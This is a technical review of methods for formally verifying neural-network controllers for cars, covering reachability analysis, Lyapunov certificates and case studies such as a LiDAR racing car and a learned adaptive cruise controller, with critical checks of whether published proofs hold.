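Suppose the toy car starts between 20 and 40 centimetres left of the centre, and the policy removes 60 per cent of the offset at each step. After one step the car is between 8 and 16 centimetres left. A program that treats the offset and the command as two separate ranges subtracts a command of 12 to 24 centimetres from an offset of 20 to 40, and calculates that the car is between 4 centimetres right and 28 centimetres left. This range is too wide because its ends pair the smallest offset with the command for the largest, and the largest offset with the command for the smallest. The width grows by 60 per cent at each step and reaches 22 metres after ten steps. The range still contains every state that the car can reach, but it is too wide to prove anything.

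Practical tools therefore track how the command depends on the state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes a verifier that encloses each operation between two linear functions and works backwards from the output until the bounds depend only on the original state. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the set of states and handles tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Other tools use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval for the remaining error. Both approaches can handle sines, products and smooth activation functions, which the mixed-integer comparison can't encode exactly.

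The result covers only the time span that the tool has computed. But if every state the car can be in at the end of that span lies inside the starting set, the same argument applies again, so the result holds for all later driving.

### A racing car in a corridor

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, applied reachability analysis to a small racing car and then tested the real car. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to train networks that turned a laser scanner's (LiDAR) measurements of the distances to the corridor walls into a steering angle. The throttle was constant, which gave a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. They wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor could drive for seven seconds, including a right-angled turn, without coming within 30 centimetres of a wall.

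To keep the bounds tight, the researchers divided the starting range into strips 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide and verified each separately. Each strip took an average of 1 to 3.3 hours, depending on the network. Twelve of the networks used 21 laser rays and had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each, and the tool verified seven of them. For one network with 41 rays, it completed 98 of 100 strips. It verified no network with 61 rays, far fewer than the 1,081 rays of the real scanner.

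The network took only about a tenth of the computing time. The laser rays took far more, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the tool must follow both cases. A policy that copies a lane-keeping MPC is easier to verify in this respect, since it receives positions and angles instead of a scan. The network of Costa Vianna and colleagues would be a good candidate, because it has 30 hidden neurons and its car model has three state variables.

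Each of the 12 networks, trained with either TD3 or DDPG, then drove the real car ten times in a corridor with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified corridor.

| Networks | Number | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 7 | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Not verified | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Trained with TD3 | 6 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
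| Trained with DDPG | 6 | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surfaces are covered. Their counts don't support this, because the verified networks were safe in 91 per cent of those runs and the unverified ones in 90 per cent. The tool crashed or ran out of time on the unverified networks, so some of them may well satisfy the property too.

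In the unmodified corridor, one verified network was safe in none of its ten runs and another in only two. Their proofs had needed the narrowest strips, which suggests that their steering reacted strongly to small changes in the input. The difficulty of the proof may therefore be a better warning sign than its outcome, although both networks also came from the less robust training algorithm.

The proofs assumed a perfect scanner. On the real car, reflected rays made the walls appear to have gaps, as *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays near the corner in simulation, one of the verified networks was safe in only 24 per cent of runs. They couldn't train a network that tolerated such faults.

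### A cruise controller and its braking rule

*Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (Lin, Verwer and Dolan, 2019) applies reachability analysis to a learned policy that keeps its distance from the car ahead in simulated traffic. The policy is a set of driving modes instead of a neural network. Each mode uses a linear formula to compute the acceleration from the gap and the two cars' speeds. The analysis covers every way the car ahead could brake, at any time and at up to 4 m/s².

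The learned controller alone can cause a collision. The human drivers in the training data never came close to one, and a version of the controller with a single mode never brakes harder than 1.7 m/s². The researchers added a rule that applies full braking when the gap falls below the distance the car covers in a set time, such as two seconds. They proved that no collision could occur with this rule in place.

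A follower that chose its acceleration at random passed the same test with the same braking rule, so the proof depends entirely on that rule and would also hold for an untrained policy. The learned part still improves the ride. With the rule added, it drove more like human drivers in simulation than a conventional controller or a neural network did.

The motorway proof also assumes that the car ahead never drives slower than 22 metres per second. Under a two-second rule, a car travelling at 33 metres per second starts braking at a gap of 66 metres, and the gap shrinks by only 15 metres while it slows to 22 metres per second. If the car ahead were stationary, stopping would take 136 metres, so the car would hit it at almost 24 metres per second. Lin, Verwer and Dolan also verified a rule based on the full braking distance, under which the car brakes early enough to stop. They advise against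 it because such large gaps would cause traffic jams.

### An energy function for the network and the car

A Lyapunov certificate covers all later time at once. Suppose the toy copy has a single neuron and commands $-0.6\tanh(x)$, where $x$ is the offset in metres. For offsets up to half a metre, $\tanh(x)$ lies between $0.92x$ and $x$, so the next offset is between 0.40 and 0.45 times the current one, and the energy $V(x)=x^2$ falls by at least 80 per cent at each step. The proof uses only the lines $0.92x$ and $x$, which enclose the neuron's curve.

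The lower line is essential. If the offset has no limit, the best lines enclosing the curve are $0$ and $x$. The next offset could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 times the current one, so the bounds no longer show that it shrinks.

Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, use this idea for whole networks and linear models. Let $v_i$ be the input of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ its output. The car's next state is $Ax+Bw$, where $A$ describes how the car moves without steering feedback and $B$ how the neurons' outputs affect it through the steering. If each neuron's curve lies between $\alpha_iv_i$ and $v_i$, then $(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(v_i-w_i)$ is never negative. With $V(x)=x^{\top}Px$, the certificate consists of a positive definite matrix $P$ and non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ such that

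$$V(Ax+Bw)-V(x)+2\sum_i\lambda_i(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(v_i-w_i)<0$$

whenever $x$ and $w$ are not both zero. The sum is never negative for the real network, so $V$ must fall. For a given network, finding $P$ and the $\lambda_i$ is a convex problem. The region $V(x)\le1$ must also lie within the state limits, because the slopes $\alpha_i$ are valid only there.

One of their examples is a simulated car on a straight road. They trained two networks, each with two layers of 10 neurons, to copy an MPC with a five-step horizon and to try to enlarge the certified region. The state limits allowed two metres of lateral offset either way. The certified regions are ellipsoids that fill about 14 and 16 per cent of the box of permitted states. An ellipsoid can fill at most 31 per cent of such a box. The network with the larger region followed the MPC less closely.

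The training method uses one set of matrices for the network and another for the proof, and gradually reduces the difference between them. Yin and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds with mismatches of 0.14 and 0.08, so the proof applies to networks slightly different from the trained ones. Solving the convex problem once more with the final weights would show whether the trained networks also meet the proof's conditions, but Yin and colleagues don't report doing this.

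### The certificate for the six steering networks

Vu and colleagues report the same type of certificate for each of the six networks they drove on their indoor track. They define a margin that is positive if the network is proved stable, and list values from 0.021 to 0.036. But no network weights can satisfy the condition printed in their paper for the car model printed there.

They set the lower slope to zero for every neuron, so the condition becomes

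$$V(Ax+Bw)-V(x)+2\sum_i\lambda_iw_i(v_i-w_i)<0 .$$

This has to hold for every combination of $x$ and $w$, including the case in which all the neurons output zero. The sum then vanishes and leaves

$$x^{\top}(A^{\top}PA-P)\,x<0\qquad\text{for every }x\ne0 .$$

In other words, the car would have to return to the lane centre without steering feedback. A real car that drives parallel to the lane, 20 centimetres left of the centre, stays 20 centimetres left. The printed model has the same property, because the first column of its continuous-time matrix is zero. If $x$ contains only a lateral offset, then $Ax=x$ and

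$$x^{\top}(A^{\top}PA-P)\,x=x^{\top}Px-x^{\top}Px=0 ,$$

which is not negative. With a constant heading error, the car drifts sideways and $V$ eventually grows, so the expression is even positive for some states. The margin must therefore be negative for all six networks.

The lower slope is the cause. Yin and colleagues warned in 2020 that setting it to zero is too coarse for analysing the stability of such systems. With positive lower slopes, the case $w=0$ leaves an extra term $-2\sum_i\lambda_i\alpha_iv_i^2$, which can make the expression negative.

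The certificate also covers a different network from the one in the vehicle. The network in the proof takes the model's four state variables as inputs. The deployed network has eight inputs, including the previous steering angle, which the proof would have to include as a fifth state variable.

The software may use a different model from the printed one, perhaps with a stabilising linear steering law, but the paper doesn't mention one. Without such an explanation, the six networks should count as uncertified. This doesn't affect the measured tracking errors, but the claim that only certified policies drove during data collection depends on the certificate.

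It would be easy to try to find a valid certificate for a straight road and a fixed speed, because with five state variables, 64 neurons and known weights, the convex problem has only 79 unknowns.

### Nonlinear models and certificates from samples

For nonlinear models, a verifier can check the Lyapunov condition directly. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial describes how to do this inside a box of states $\mathcal B$. For every state in the box, the verifier must show either that $V(x)\ge\rho$, or that the next state is also in $\mathcal B$ and $V$ has fallen by at least a fixed fraction. The part of the box with $V(x)<\rho$ is then invariant, and every state in it converges to the target. The verifier first searches for a state that violates the condition, and computes bounds only if it finds none.

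*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains a controller and its Lyapunov function together, with path tracking as one of two examples. It first certifies a small region around the target, then extends that region ring by ring. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses reachability analysis, and one of its benchmarks is a car model with four state variables, controlled by a network with a single hidden layer. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a theorem prover.

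Some benchmarks simplify the physics to make verification easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov problem for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, in which a small network replaces the equations of motion. Extending a proof from that network to the quadrotor requires a separate bound on the network's error.

If a proof takes too long, researchers often check sampled states instead. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) tested a learned safety filter whose training had enforced the safety condition only at sampled states, and just 46.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. The paper's proposed method verifies the controller that follows the plans of a 756-neuron planner.

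Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine sampling with training by gradually enlarging the region of starting states in which the policy passes a statistical test. They find that the size of the final region indicates, before the policy runs on hardware, how good it is. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports high safety rates for learned certificates in small-scale racing. One certificate uses a model with only position, heading and speed, so it ignores tyre slip.

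### Where a reference still helps

| | Comparison with a robust MPC | Reachability analysis | Lyapunov certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | An MPC with a proven tolerance, and an error bound throughout its invariant set | Tight bounds on the network and the car model | A function that falls at every step throughout a region |
| What it proves | The policy keeps the MPC's limits | The car reaches no unsafe state in the computed time | The car stays in the region and settles |
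| Why a safe policy may fail | It drives differently from the MPC | The bounds grow too fast | The chosen function or the bounds are unsuitable |

All three depend on the car model. The two direct methods also require someone to find a suitable region or function, and an MPC can often supply one.

A reachability proof for seven seconds also covers all later time if the car ends in the MPC's terminal set and a simple controller then takes over and keeps it there, as in the trials of Hertneck and colleagues. If the network is to stay in control, the engineer must also prove that the network keeps the car in the set.

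The MPC's optimal cost is a natural first candidate for a Lyapunov function. A good candidate matters because earlier training methods could usually only improve a controller and Lyapunov function that already worked, as *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out. Those methods started from carefully tuned linear controllers or from reinforcement learning.

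When a verifier finds a state in which the policy fails, the engineer can add the MPC's command for that state to the training data, as in DAgger. If no plan within the limits exists from that state, retraining cannot fix the failure, and the certified region has to exclude the state.

The MPC itself may also need verification, because a real solver often stops before it reaches the optimum. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) analyses controllers that take a fixed number of gradient steps towards the best plan. It treats each gradient step as part of the system and tracks the reachable states through all of them. For a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a horizon of only six time steps, the slope of the cost with respect to the first command is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator. A small network that copies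 such a controller could be easier to verify than the controller.
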